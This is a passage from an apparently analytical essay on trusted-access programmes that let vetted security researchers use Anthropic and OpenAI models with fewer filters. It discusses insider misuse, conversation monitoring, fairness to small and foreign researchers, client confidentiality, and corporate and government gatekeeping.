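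These rules also don't stop an approved employee who decides to misuse the model. User limits help by keeping the number of approved employees small. Anthropic lets Red Team and Specialized members add only people from the team named in the application, and an organisation that exceeds its limit in the API console loses access in every workspace until it complies. The developer has to detect any remaining misuse in stored conversations. An insider's work may look just like an honest colleague's until a stolen file turns up, so trusted access works best when the employer also checks which systems its testers attack.

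### Small and foreign researchers

Formal checks favour people who work for large organisations. Wybitul admits that access controls create inequities, and a rule requiring an employer's email address would exclude every independent researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic are less strict than this, and both accept individuals. Anthropic's limit on individuals is easier to justify by security than by competence. A company can give its testers managed devices and check their backgrounds, and nobody does this for someone who works alone. A lone researcher may, however, be more skilled than a firm that meets the requirements.

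An applicant's location can also affect the decision. In an October edition of its rules, Anthropic says it may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it works in, or the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but honest researchers can't change their country's laws, and better evidence of skill won't help them. Some will use open-weight models instead, without any monitoring.

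Both companies say they want wider access. OpenAI writes that advanced defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and it has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for open-source security. Money helps only those defenders who qualify but can't pay. Tools like Claude Security are more useful for those who can't qualify, because they deliver patches without requiring anyone to trust the user with the model.

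### Client confidentiality

A penetration tester's conversation with a model may contain a client's passwords, network plans and unfixed flaws. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the Anthropic programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in return for fewer filters. The client carries much of the risk and may not know about it unless the tester raises it. A store of such conversations would also be a valuable target for spies.

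The argument for monitoring is that nobody can certify good intent in advance, so a developer that kept no record of what approved users did would have little chance of catching a dishonest one. Anthropic's exemption from retention covers internal use but not client work, where confidentiality matters most. Storage under the customer's control would be a reasonable compromise if the developer could still investigate a flagged conversation, but it isn't generally available yet. Until it is, a careful testing firm should get its client's written consent or keep the most sensitive material away from the model.

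### Private companies as gatekeepers

These programmes give a few companies some control over who can do advanced security research. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also sells its own scanning tool while deciding which security firms may build products on the same models, and OpenAI is in a similar position with Codex Security. An applicant who suspected either company of treating it unfairly as a competitor would have trouble proving it, though these facts don't show that this has happened.

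As attackers use AI to work faster, a security team without comparable tools may be unable to do its job. This weakens the case for letting Anthropic decide who can use its best model without the usual safeguards. Supporters of the programmes could argue that any company may decide whom to supply with something dangerous, and that people can still look for flaws without Anthropic's permission. That argument was strong when models were only a convenience.

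Involving the US government makes the decisions more accountable in one sense, because officials answer to the public. Officials may also know about threats that a company doesn't. But their involvement also gives the US government a say in whether, for example, a European grid operator can use Claude to test its own equipment. The operator's own regulator would be better placed to confirm that the test is authorised.

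Wybitul's idea of leaving verification to outside bodies would help. Anthropic already relies on such bodies for much of its evidence, including testing accreditations and membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. If several developers accepted the same credential, a small firm could go through verification once instead of applying to each developer separately, and it could take any appeal to a body that doesn't sell a competing product. The developers would still have to watch for misuse on their own services, and a shared credential would be more valuable to steal.
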